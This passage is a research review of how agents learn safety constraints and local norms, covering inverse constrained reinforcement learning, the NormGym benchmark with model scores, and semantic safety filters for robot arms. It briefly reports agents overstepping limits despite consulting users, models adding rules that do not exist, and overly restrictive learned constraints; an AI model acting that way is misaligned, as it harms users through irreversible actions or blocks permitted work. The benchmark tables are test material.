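*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) infers a constraint from experts doing different tasks. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Seeing more tasks can also reveal what is allowed, as a porter who also delivers sheets would show that the linen room is open. The method alternates between two steps. It trains an agent for each task under the current constraint, then looks for behaviour that earns these agents more reward than the experts got and picks the constraint that penalises the agents most relative to the experts. It may choose only constraints that every expert satisfies.

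The test environment was a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could walk through walls, with a penalty of 1 per step. Experts demonstrated ten tasks with different starting points and goals. When the method learned from the demonstrations for only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten did not work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks roughly recovered the real walls, and the agents matched the experts' reward and safety.

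The agents were scored on the same ten tasks, so only theory supports applying the learned constraint to new ones. To identify a constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues would need as many sufficiently different expert policies as there are pairs of state and action. A grid of 81 squares with eight moves would require 648 policies, and in each the expert must have been giving up reward because of the constraint. They regard this as too much to ask, and prove a weaker result for new tasks that come from the same source as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the agent is about as safe as the experts on average, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. This result would cover a porter's next ordinary job, but not necessarily an unusual one.

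All of this assumes that the tasks share one set of rules. Suppose a designer pools demonstrations from a warehouse, where workers push boxes aside, with demonstrations from a hospital, where staff walk around them. Every warehouse demonstration violates a ban on pushing, so the algorithm discards the ban, and the robot pushes boxes in the hospital. Scobee and Sastry's method has the same weakness, because it cannot learn a rule that even one demonstration breaks. If the designer uses only the hospital demonstrations, the robot makes unnecessary detours in the warehouse.

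The designer could let the constraint depend on a description of the setting. But as with a context-conditioned penalty, demonstrations from only these two places would not show whether the constraint should depend on the people or the floor.

### New goals, bodies and layouts

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) ran an early transfer test with complex simulated robots. They replaced the list of candidate bans with a neural network that rates every combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). They alternated between training the agent to earn reward while avoiding what the network currently forbids, and training the network to lower its ratings for what the agent does but the expert does not, and raise them for what the expert does. An extra penalty on bans keeps them as few as possible.

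The network learned the constraint from a four-legged robot, the Ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Walking backwards was easier, but the rules prohibited going more than 3 units behind the start. The researchers then applied the learned constraint to two other robots. One was an Ant with two disabled legs. The other, a simple robot called Point, had a different body and earned reward for moving in a circle of radius 10. Both reached the expert's level of reward while staying within the boundary.

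Constraints from two comparison methods also transferred without any violations. But robots trained under them earned less reward than a robot that ignored the boundary, even though that robot's run ended when it crossed. These constraints forbade so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks, which a count of violations alone would not have shown. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated both transfers with a newer method, which did slightly better than one earlier method and much better than two others on both reward and violations.

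To transfer the constraint to Point, the researchers first had to retrain the network on the Ant's position alone, because its other inputs described the Ant's own body. The researchers, not the algorithm, therefore decided what the rule could depend on. Position was a good choice because the boundary stayed in place. The obstacles also stayed in place in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), in which a robot learned to avoid four cups and still avoided them from new starting points and with new targets. If someone had moved the cups, a constraint that recorded only their old positions would have kept the robot away from where the cups used to be.

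A constraint based on what a place contains can still apply when the layout changes. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) used grids that penalised certain square colours, actions and positions. An agent learned these constraints from 50 demonstrations, then moved to a grid with a new start, a new goal, and coloured squares and restricted positions in new places. Both this agent and one starting from scratch received 50 demonstrations in the new grid, and the agent with earlier training learned faster and performed better. The test doesn't show how that agent would have behaved before anyone had shown it the new restricted positions.

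### New dynamics

A learned constraint can also forbid more than the original rule did. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver crossing a forest, whose rule is not to hit a tree. A good driver also never gets so close to a tree, at such speed, that a crash is unavoidable. The demonstrations are therefore equally consistent with a ban on hitting trees and a ban on every situation in which a crash is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the standard method learns the larger ban. Control engineers call the set of banned situations a backward reachable tube, and its size depends on the car's brakes and steering.

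The test used two simulated vehicles and one round obstacle. The agile vehicle could vary its speed and its turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the clumsy one by up to 0.7. Each vehicle produced about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. The constraint learned from the agile vehicle roughly matched the obstacle, while the one learned from the clumsy vehicle covered a noticeably larger area.

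A clumsy vehicle can therefore safely use an agile vehicle's constraint, provided it accounts for its own braking ability when planning ahead, but an agile vehicle that uses a clumsy one's constraint will avoid places it could safely enter. Qadri and colleagues also expect a clumsy vehicle to be somewhat too cautious when it uses a moderately agile vehicle's constraint. This does not seem to follow from their assumption that the clumsy vehicle's hopeless positions include all of the moderately agile vehicle's, because a vehicle that avoids the larger set already avoids the smaller one.

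Every vehicle must avoid the trees, but the margin around them should have changed with the vehicle and did not. To separate the rule from the margin, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several different vehicles and keeping only what all of them forbid, which would include the trees themselves.

### Why a constraint can transfer better than a reward

A robot could infer a correction to its reward instead of a constraint, subtracting points in places the expert avoided. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a path through an unsafe place earns 2 points and a safe path earns 1, yet the expert takes the safe one. Subtracting 1.5 points for the unsafe place explains this choice, because the unsafe path is then worth 0.5. In a new environment,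 stronger winds and higher rewards change the unsafe path to 2.5 points and the safe path to 0.5. After the same correction, the unsafe path is worth 1 point, so the robot takes it, whereas a robot that had inferred a constraint would still avoid it.

Yue and colleagues also compared the two approaches in four grid worlds. In training, reaching the goal earned 1 point and the agent moved randomly 5% of the time. In the new environments, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 points, and random moves were twice as common. The agents with reward corrections entered forbidden squares, while those with inferred constraints learned to avoid them and came close to the expert's reward.

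Learning the constraint takes more data than learning a correction. Yue and colleagues' bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², apart from constants, which is 100 if γ is 0.9. Their safety guarantee covers only what both environments forbid, so it gives no protection against a danger that exists only in the new one. It holds for hard constraints but not for soft ones, where a change in dynamics can offset the cost much as a higher reward offsets a correction. Even with soft constraints, the inferred cost transfers better than a correction because changes in the reward don't affect it. Another theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses in the new environment, but it assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments.

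The experiments with the boundary, the cups and the forbidden squares also relied on that assumption. Success in them shows that a method separated the rule from the task, but not that the agent can tell when the rule no longer applies, since an agent that never revised a constraint would do very well on all of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that real constraints often depend on context, as when a car merges onto a highway and the right limits vary with the traffic, the road and the weather. A car that learned its following distance in dry weather and kept it on ice would follow too closely, even though it applied its learned constraint perfectly.

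### Limits given as a number

Another approach is to tell the agent its new limit. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a single agent that receives the limit α as a number and adjusts without retraining. Their example is a car that drives more cautiously in a crowded city than on an empty highway.

Their method first learns to predict how much reward and cost will follow from an action under a given cost limit. It multiplies two sets of learned features, one describing the state and action and the other describing the limit, so that it can make these predictions for limits it never trained on. For each of many limits, it then calculates which actions earn the most reward within that limit and trains the agent to imitate them.

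Yao and colleagues gathered experience under limits of 20, 40 and 60, and tested limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. The simulated robots received penalties for leaving a safe area or, in the running tasks, for going too fast. The table shows how far their penalties exceeded the ten new limits, on average. The researchers tried two learning algorithms for each of the simpler approaches, so those columns give a range.

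| Task | Yao and colleagues' method | Limit added as an ordinary input | Blend of agents trained for the nearest limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 3.53 to 6.29 | 3.40 to 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 to 14.63 | 9.14 to 11.07 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 to 19.44 | 0.21 to 7.23 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 to 12.72 | 11.18 to 60.39 |
| Ant, running | 3.25 | 7.76 to 22.90 | 0.03 to 6.73 |

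Giving the agent the number was not enough, probably because it learned too little from three examples about what the number meant. Blending was safer than the new method in two cases but earned less reward in both, and much less with the circling drone. The averages don't show which limits the robots exceeded. An excess of 3.25 would hardly matter with a limit of 70 but would be serious with a limit of 10.

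This is good evidence that an agent can handle a limit it has not seen. But changing the limit changes only how much cost the agent may incur. What counts as a cost stays the same, so a new limit cannot change which of two behaviours is worse. The same is true of a single strictness number for each place in the surveys of everyday behaviour.

Someone also has to choose the cost limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) usually set a separate limit for each task, but also tested a limit of 20 on all of them. In two of the six tasks, pushing an object and pressing buttons, the reward fell to nearly zero for every method, including one that knew the true costs. For comparing algorithms, the limit should therefore have varied by task. Whether it should vary outside a benchmark is less obvious, since people who would accept 20 collisions from a robot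 on an easy job may not accept 40 just because the next job is harder.

A low cost limit can also reduce the reward an agent earns. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) trains agents from recorded data to stay within a cost budget. On one button-pressing task, one version of its method had an average cost of 0.97 and a reward of 0.16, while a competing method had a cost of 4.31 and a reward of 0.68. The 0.97 average had a large spread of 1.33, so some runs probably had much higher costs.

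Agents can also adapt to problems in which the costs are new. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an agent a cost budget and several attempts at an unfamiliar problem. The agent learns from the record of its earlier actions, rewards and costs, without any change to its network, and is meant to improve while staying within the budget. If the agent has to incur a cost to discover it, though, this approach is better suited to minor harms, such as scuffed floors, than to serious ones, such as deleted records.

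### Limits given in words

Unlike a numerical limit, a constraint written in words can change what counts as a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) built HazardWorld, a set of simulated tasks that give the agent its constraint as ordinary text. One part of their agent turns the text into a representation of which states are off limits and when, and another part uses this to choose actions. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and reduced violations by a factor of 1.8. It could apply what it had learned about constraints while learning new tasks, but its absolute performance remained weak.

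That agent had to learn the language largely from its own training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses pre-trained language models instead. One model condenses the constraint, the program describes the agent's situation in text, and a third component uses both to predict whether the agent is breaking the rule. Each task came with 20 different constraints. Training didn't require anyone to specify when the agent had actually broken a rule, which is useful in a new setting where nobody has done so. The component sometimes misclassified risky but permitted actions as violations, which made the agent too cautious.

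*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes the same step for agents that work with text, turning a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" into a cost function. How hard this is depends on how directly the agent can observe what the rule refers to. An agent told to avoid lava needs only to recognize lava, but one told not to reveal private data has to know which data are private and who may see them, and the answer can differ between two offices that use the same sentence. Rewording a familiar ban is therefore a much easier test for an agent than keeping the wording and moving the agent to an office with different customs.

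## Interaction experiments: learning the norms of a place by asking, watching and being corrected

A newcomer to an office can learn its customs by asking colleagues, watching what they do, or noticing how they react when somebody gets something wrong. Researchers have given agents all three kinds of evidence: answers, other agents' behaviour, and sanctions, which are visible signs of disapproval after a violation. Somebody has to take the time to answer questions, the agent has to spend time watching, and sanctions usually come after the damage is done.

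### Asking in every room

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, took the humanoid robot Pepper through ten rooms on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each room, Pepper filmed its surroundings and either guessed the kind of room or reported that it was a new kind, and it was right in eight of the ten. An experimenter then typed in the correct label, and Pepper asked three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there. It chose which actions to ask about at random from six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, walking, and watching through its camera.

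Pepper stores what it learns as statements of the form "in context C, action A is D, with interval [α, β]", where D is obligatory, forbidden or permissible. The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining uncertain evidence. The lower number, called belief, is the share of the evidence that directly supports the statement. The upper number, called plausibility, is the share that does not contradict it, or 1 minus the belief in the opposite. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) translate [1, 1] as true, [0, 0] as false and [0, 1] as complete ignorance. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that the robot has heard nothing or that it has heard as many people say yes as no. With intervals, the first case is [0, 1] and the second is [0.5, 0.5].

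Pepper's norms follow a framework that Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, had proposed earlier. Their rule for new evidence is a weighted average:

new belief = p₁ · old belief + p₂ · belief given the new evidence

new plausibility = p₁ · old plausibility + p₂ · plausibility given the new evidence

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Suppose somebody in one library tells the robot that it may not talk quietly, so the interval for permission is [0, 0]. In a second library, somebody tells it that it may talk quietly. If a firm yes counts as [1, 1] and the weights are equal, the new belief is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The new plausibility is the same, so the interval becomes [0.5, 0.5]. If the robot trusts the second person less and sets p₂ to 0.2, the interval becomes [0.2, 0.2].

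Pepper received these two answers in this order, but Ayub and Wagner report an interval of [0, 0.5]. With equal weights, the rule gives that result only if the "yes" counts as [0, 1], meaning no information. A "yes" followed by a "no" would then give [0.5, 1], so two robots that visited the same libraries in opposite orders would learn different norms.

Pepper's certainty also rested on little evidence. It asked 30 questions and recorded norms for 24 combinations of room type and action. Six of these norms have mixed intervals, which require two answers each, so the other 18 must rest on one answer each. Every time Pepper repeated a question in a second room of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. The experimenter had based the answers on earlier research into norms, so the conflicts may reflect disagreement among people more than differences between rooms. Either way, one answer in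 one library did not justify certainty about libraries in general.

Ayub and Wagner left using these norms to future work, so they did not test whether Pepper would lower its voice in a library. All the questions were about permission, although the framework also covers obligations and prohibitions. The method also assumes that people answer correctly. Sarathy and colleagues give less weight to unreliable sources, but somebody still has to decide whether a librarian's answer should get more weight than a visitor's.

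An agent that is unsure where it is can also learn the wrong norm. Sarathy and colleagues tested this with survey answers about what people may do in a library and in a boardroom. 42% of respondents thought talking was permitted in the library, and all of them thought it was permitted in the boardroom. Two simulated agents learned from these answers as they moved from the library into the boardroom. One always knew where it was, and its interval for whether talking was permitted in the library was [0.27, 0.64], which contains the true figure of 0.42. The other was unsure near the doorway and counted what it observed there towards both places. The extra observations made it more confident but less accurate, with a narrower interval of [0.57, 0.78] that excludes the true figure.

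### Attaching a norm to a role

Asking about every action in every room takes a long time, but many places share a structure, as shops in different towns do even when their goods and tills look different. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) therefore groups norms with roles, actions and objects into an abstract institution, instead of attaching them to a particular place. In the store institution, a buyer must get the goods and then pay at the place for paying.

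To use the institution in a real place, somebody maps each abstract element to something there. The researchers call this grounding. They trained a robot called Robby in a simulated store and then applied what it had learned to a robot called Forky in a simulated factory yard:

| Institution | Store | Factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Robby | Forky |
| Get | pick up | lift |
| Goods | battery | box on a conveyor belt |
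| Pay | transfer money | leave the box |
| Place for paying | cash register | container hatch |

Robby used reinforcement learning and earned its main reward only when its behaviour met all the norms. With 13 items on sale, a robot that received full details of every object learned to meet them all in only one of ten trials. A robot that received details only of the objects in the grounding succeeded in nearly every trial. The second robot also didn't need the information that the goods were a battery, and when the researchers changed the goods to a drill, it bought the drill.

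In the factory yard, Forky had to find a moving box, lift it and take it to the hatch. It managed this in most episodes using Robby's policy without further training, while a robot trained from scratch achieved almost nothing in 4 million steps. The transfer is impressive because the layout, the robot's speed and the objects had all changed. But Forky was reusing a pattern of behaviour, fetching a particular thing and then taking it to a particular place. The researchers had written the norms themselves and decided that leaving a box at a hatch counted as paying.

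The framework therefore helps an agent follow a known norm in a new place, but not discover the place's own norms. If the factory required workers to scan each box first, Forky would not learn this from the store institution. With grounding, a robot entering a shop could ask which objects are for sale and where to pay, instead of asking about every possible action. But a wrong answer would have wide effects. A robot that mistook the stock for free samples would carry it out of the door without breaking any norm it knew. Tomic and colleagues also note that people often follow the norms of several institutions at once, such as paying in a shop while avoiding bumping into people, whereas their robots follow the norms of only one.

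### Watching what others do

An agent that watches people learns what they do, which may differ from what they approve of. People often cheat, for example, although most think cheating is wrong. Olson and Forbus built a system that learns norms from typed sentences and records how common a behaviour is separately from whether it is acceptable. "People never eat on the bus" is about the first, and "You should not eat on the bus" is about the second. Silence can also be ambiguous. A child who sees another customer throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor, without anyone objecting, can't tell whether this is required or merely allowed.

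In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) infer norms from behaviour by assuming that everyone in a community mostly follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. If several agents keep passing up something they would want, a shared norm probably explains it. The setting is a Markov game, a decision problem in which several agents act at once and each has its own reward. The agents earn reward for eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some of the land belongs to particular agents, and each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

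A program generated 68 possible norms by combining features of this world. There were 31 prohibitions, such as not stepping on a square with an apple on somebody else's land, and 37 obligations, such as cleaning the river when it is more than 30% dirty if you are a cleaner. The learner gave each one a starting probability of 0.05 and then updated it after each action it observed:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) · P(norm)

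P(action | norm) ∝ exp(value of the action to an agent that follows the norm)

Suppose a learner watches agents come to an apple on somebody else's land. An agent would walk round the apple with probability 0.2 if no norm protected it and 0.9 if one did, and would otherwise take it. Each detour the learner sees therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. From a starting probability of 5%, one detour raises it to 19%, two to 52%, three to 83% and four to 96%. The learner in the experiments adopts a norm once its probability reaches 95%, so four detours would be enough. If an agent then took an apple, the probability would fall to 73%. Scobee and Sastry's constraint method, by contrast, discards a rule after one violation.

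One learner acquired most of five norms within 300 steps, without any sanctions, by watching three experienced agents that followed them. Earlier methods that learned norms by trial and error had needed millions of steps. The learner reached a confidence of only about 0.4 that the farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such norm existed.

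The learner also adopted many norms that the others did not have. By the end it had adopted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. A quarter of the way through, these figures were 25% and 47%, so more watching helped it find real norms but also led it to accept more false ones. For example, it learned not to move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The river rarely got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was. Some of the false norms were harmless, since an agent that cleans the river when it is 30% dirty loses nothing by also believing that it must do so at 40%.

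False norms matter more because the agents follow whatever norms they have learned. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that people, unlike their agents, also decide when it makes sense to follow a norm and adapt norms to new circumstances. An agent that had learned to keep off its neighbour's land would presumably stay off it even if the neighbour's orchard were on fire. In another experiment, three learners started with no established norms and came to agree on some by watching one another, but many of these norms served no purpose. An agent that learns mainly from other agents could therefore pick up rules that no person wanted.

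Like the constraint methods, Oldenburg and Tan's learner assumes that everybody shares one set of rules. It could attach an obligation to a role, but it never moved to a community with different norms. A person who saw a visiting warehouse crew push boxes aside in a hospital might notice that only the visitors did it. *Rational learners and parochial norms* proposes that people use the available evidence to work out which groups a new norm covers, instead of assuming that it applies to only one group.

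### Learning from sanctions in NormGym

Language models learn a great deal about ordinary manners in training, as their predictions of survey ratings show. A model that keeps quiet in a simulated library may be applying a norm from its training rather than learning one from the people around it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by giving communities arbitrary norms. For example, customers in one café are allowed to move only on even-numbered turns, a rule that a model would not have learned in training.

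NormGym is a grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a bank, a hospital and a post office. A newcomer joins a community of scripted agents and has to reach a target, such as a chair or the counter, and then leave. Each community has one hidden norm out of 50, from four families:

| Family | Number of norms | What decides whether a move is allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | where the agent goes | nobody may leave by the left door |
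| Procedure | 11 | how or when it moves | nobody may move on two consecutive turns |
| Coordination | 16 | where other agents are | the queue goes one step right from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | who is using a shared resource, or which group the agent belongs to | only one agent at a time may be in a marked zone |

An agent can always break the norm, since no wall stops it. If it does, a red X visible to everyone appears on it for one turn. An agent loses 20 points for a violation, 5 for a collision and 0.1 for each step. It earns 10 for each of the two goals, so one violation cancels the reward for reaching both. The newcomer can learn from its own red Xs, from those of others, and from moves that bring no X.

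The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm, and at least one scripted agent ignores the norm so there are violations to observe. At each step, a language model chooses the newcomer's move and writes down its current guess at the norm. After the 200 steps, it can't revise that statement. The newcomer then takes three tests in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in an unfamiliar layout where the same norm applies. Each test is set up so that the shortest route breaks the norm. To succeed, the newcomer must reach both goals without violating it.

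| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new layout | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (better of two versions) | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
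| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The three strongest models could nearly always do the task, so they failed mostly by breaking the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so it had more trouble discovering the norm than following it. The human figure is generous because, for each of the 25 norms, it uses the best performance among about four people. The researchers meant it only to show that people could solve the tasks.

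The reinforcement learners did badly even after training for a million steps on each norm. One of them reached every goal when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7% of them with the penalties in place. It seems to have learned that moving was risky without learning which moves were forbidden. Similarly, agents with too large an impact penalty stopped moving.

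Claude Opus 5's success rate fell by only 4 percentage points in the new layouts, while the better reinforcement learner lost most of its success. A norm stated in words, such as "leave by the left door", can still guide an agent when the door is somewhere else. However, the community in the new layout always had the same norm as the café, so success doesn't show that the newcomer would notice when an old norm no longer holds. The transfer tests of learned constraints have the same limitation.

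Li and colleagues also checked whether the models were just copying the other agents. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. On one of those, it interpreted the pauses as a custom of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

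The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their statements of the norm improved most after they received a red cross themselves, less after another agent did, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, and the model kept its rule. It revised the rule only when its own move brought a red cross. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own violations.

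The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. They also added rules that did not exist. 43% of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements had no basis in the norm or the instructions. In one case it correctly described how the queue bent to the left but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Tan's learner had a similar weakness, although it worked completely differently.

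Training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, helped only a little. The researchers trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version practised both choosing permitted actions and judging whether other agents' actions were permitted, and its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%. It still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more.

### When the first violation is one too many

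In NormGym, a newcomer that violates a norm loses some points and carries on. If the hidden norm were "never delete anything on this server", the newcomer might learn it only by destroying somebody's records. An agent that has to violate norms to learn them is therefore unsuitable wherever a single violation does lasting harm, however quickly it learns. Sanctions in NormGym are also immediate and public, whereas in the real world the owner of a deleted file may not notice until months later.

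The obvious reply is that an agent can ask first. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that an action is forbidden, a violation would cost *H*, and a question costs *c*. If the answer is reliable and the agent loses little by giving up a forbidden action, it should ask whenever

p · H > c

With a 5% chance of harm and NormGym's penalty of 20 points, the expected loss is 1 point, so a question that deducts 1 point is barely worth asking. If the harm is 2,000 points, the expected loss is 100 points, and the agent should ask even if it thinks the chance of harm is one in a thousand.

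GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about nine times out of ten once it knew the norm, which supports asking. But the researchers gave it the norm, and an agent that has to ask must know what to ask about. Pepper asked about three of its six actions, chosen at random, so in any one room it had an even chance of missing the one that mattered most. An agent with hundreds of commands and only three questions would almost certainly miss it, unless it chose its questions by how much damage each action could do. The agent also has to suspect that something might be wrong. If it is sure it is working on a disposable copy, it puts *p* close to zero and sees no reason to ask. Some agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests did consult the user and still overstepped.

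Watching also avoids the first violation, but it takes longer and, as with the porter who never needed the linen room, works only if others have had a reason to do the forbidden thing. Current models also make poor use of what they see, as the 173 ignored moves show. Watchers tend to infer too many prohibitions, but this does less harm here than elsewhere. An agent that wrongly thinks it may not delete a file can ask and lose a minute, but it can't undo a deletion it wrongly thought was allowed.

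Correction is still useful if it comes before the damage. Tomic and colleagues suggest that robots learn norms in simulation first and then adjust to the real world from a safer starting point. This works only for norms that the designers know well enough to simulate, which excludes most local customs. In software, a staging system such as YoloFS lets the user reject a deletion before it becomes permanent, so the person whose norm was broken can correct the agent without losing anything. The agent has to ask before taking actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email that might reach the wrong person.

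## Robot tests: physical limits that depend on objects, people and rooms

A file system can hold an agent's changes until someone reviews them, but a spill onto a laptop can't be stopped once the water is falling. Many robots therefore have a safety filter, a program that checks each commanded movement just before the motors carry it out and alters any that would break a limit. Most filters enforce geometric limits, such as not hitting the table, but these aren't enough for a robot carrying an open cup of water. The robot should hold the cup level and keep it out of the space above a laptop, but may tip it freely over a sink. Both spaces look equally empty to a camera, so the limit has to be based on what the objects are.

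### From camera images to a limit on movement

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter of this kind for a real robot arm. The system first maps the scene using 50 to 200 images from a depth camera. Software picks out the objects, merges the views of each one into a cloud of 3D points, and gives each object the best-fitting label from a standard list.

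A language model, GPT-4o, then receives a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one other object. It answers separate questions about whether it is unsafe to hold the first object above, under or around the second, whether the arm should be more cautious near the second object, and whether the gripper may rotate. For a cup of water and a laptop, it answers that the cup must not go above the laptop, the arm should be cautious, and the gripper should not rotate. A dry sponge may pass over the same laptop.

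The program turns each answer into a shape. For "not above the laptop", it extends the laptop's points upward beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around them. A function *h* of the gripper's position is negative inside this surface, zero on it and positive outside, so the limit is *h* ≥ 0.

Finally, the filter compares the commanded joint speeds, u_cmd, with what the limits allow. It chooses the speeds *u* that

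minimize ‖u − u_cmd‖², provided that dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α limits how fast the arm can approach the boundary. In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and h²/4 when the arm had to be cautious. At h = 0.4, h can fall by at most 0.16 per second, or 0.04 with caution. At the boundary, h must not fall at all, so the arm has to stop or slide along the surface. The filter repeats this calculation 45 times a second and applies similar conditions to collisions and joint limits.

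The filter adds a penalty for rotating the cup, because an outright ban might leave no movement that meets every condition. It can therefore allow some tilt to follow the command more closely, but it must still keep the cup out of the space above the laptop.

### What the hardware trials measured

Brunke and colleagues steered the arm by remote control through three tabletop scenes, with five trajectories for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The table shows the average share of time during which the arm broke at least one limit.

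| Objects on the table | In the gripper | No filter | Filter for geometric limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | dry sponge | 11% | 0% |
| Books | cup of water | 70% | 65% |
| Laptop and books | nothing | 36% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | lit candle | 65% | 51% |
| Laptop and books | cup of water | 59% | 42% |
| Balloons and paper towel | cup of water | 28% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | lit candle | 50% | 50% |
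| Balloons and paper towel | knife | 49% | 31% |

With the full filter, the figure was 0% in every row. For the cup of water, the geometric filter was not enough near books but was enough near balloons and a paper towel, apparently because the language model did not label holding water over those as unsafe. The cup had different limits on different tables, though nobody had written a rule for either one.

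The researchers counted violations against limits that the system itself had generated, so the zeros are less informative than they look. If the map had missed the laptop, the system would have generated no limit for it, and the researchers would have counted no violation. The trials show that the filter enforces its limits on a moving arm, which is a real achievement, but they don't show that those limits are the right ones.

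A separate test covers part of that gap. Brunke and colleagues wrote down more than 50 correct limits, including some for objects and scenes that were not in the robot trials. When asked about one pair at a time, the language model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the limits it produced were correct. When it had to list everything at once, these figures fell to 78% and 29%. Missing a limit is more dangerous than adding an unnecessary one, so the 99% is encouraging. But even when the model was asked about one pair at a time, about four in ten of its limits were unnecessary, and each of those could make the robot take a pointless detour. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until the model did well enough on this dataset, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new one.

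In a real kitchen, the filter supervised learned controllers on five transport tasks, with five trials of each. It kept the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove. It did not seem to slow people down. In a small user study, operators moving a bottle completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and they broke limits 0% of the time with it and 5% without it. Nothing in these scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the tests did not cover pets or small children moving around the room.

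### Changing the limit without retraining

The limits in Brunke's filter change when the arm picks up a different object. But people may also want a different limit for the same objects. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an arm sweeping clutter from a table. It must first keep objects out of one region, and later collect them there while keeping them out of another. The paper's filter lets the user change the limit by showing the robot a picture of what it should prevent.

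The filter uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. A second network learns to measure how similar two scenes are in the respect that matters for the task, which in sweeping is where the objects lie. In training, the filter treats randomly chosen images from the robot's experience as scenes to avoid. For each image, it learns how similar the scene will become to that image even if the arm moves in the way that best prevents this. If that unavoidable similarity would exceed a threshold after the next commanded movement, the filter takes over.

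The researchers set the threshold using pairs of images that people or a program had labelled as matching or not. They chose it so that the filter should recognize at least a given share of the matching pairs, which was 90% in the main sweeping experiment. Raising that share to 99% made the arm keep objects farther from the forbidden region.

In a simulated driving task, the adjustable filter kept the car safe from 92.4% of starting positions where safety was possible. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle scored 90.8% on that obstacle, so making the filter adjustable did not reduce safety much. The adjustable filter's score fell to 83.6% when it used the world model's own similarity measure instead of the learned one.

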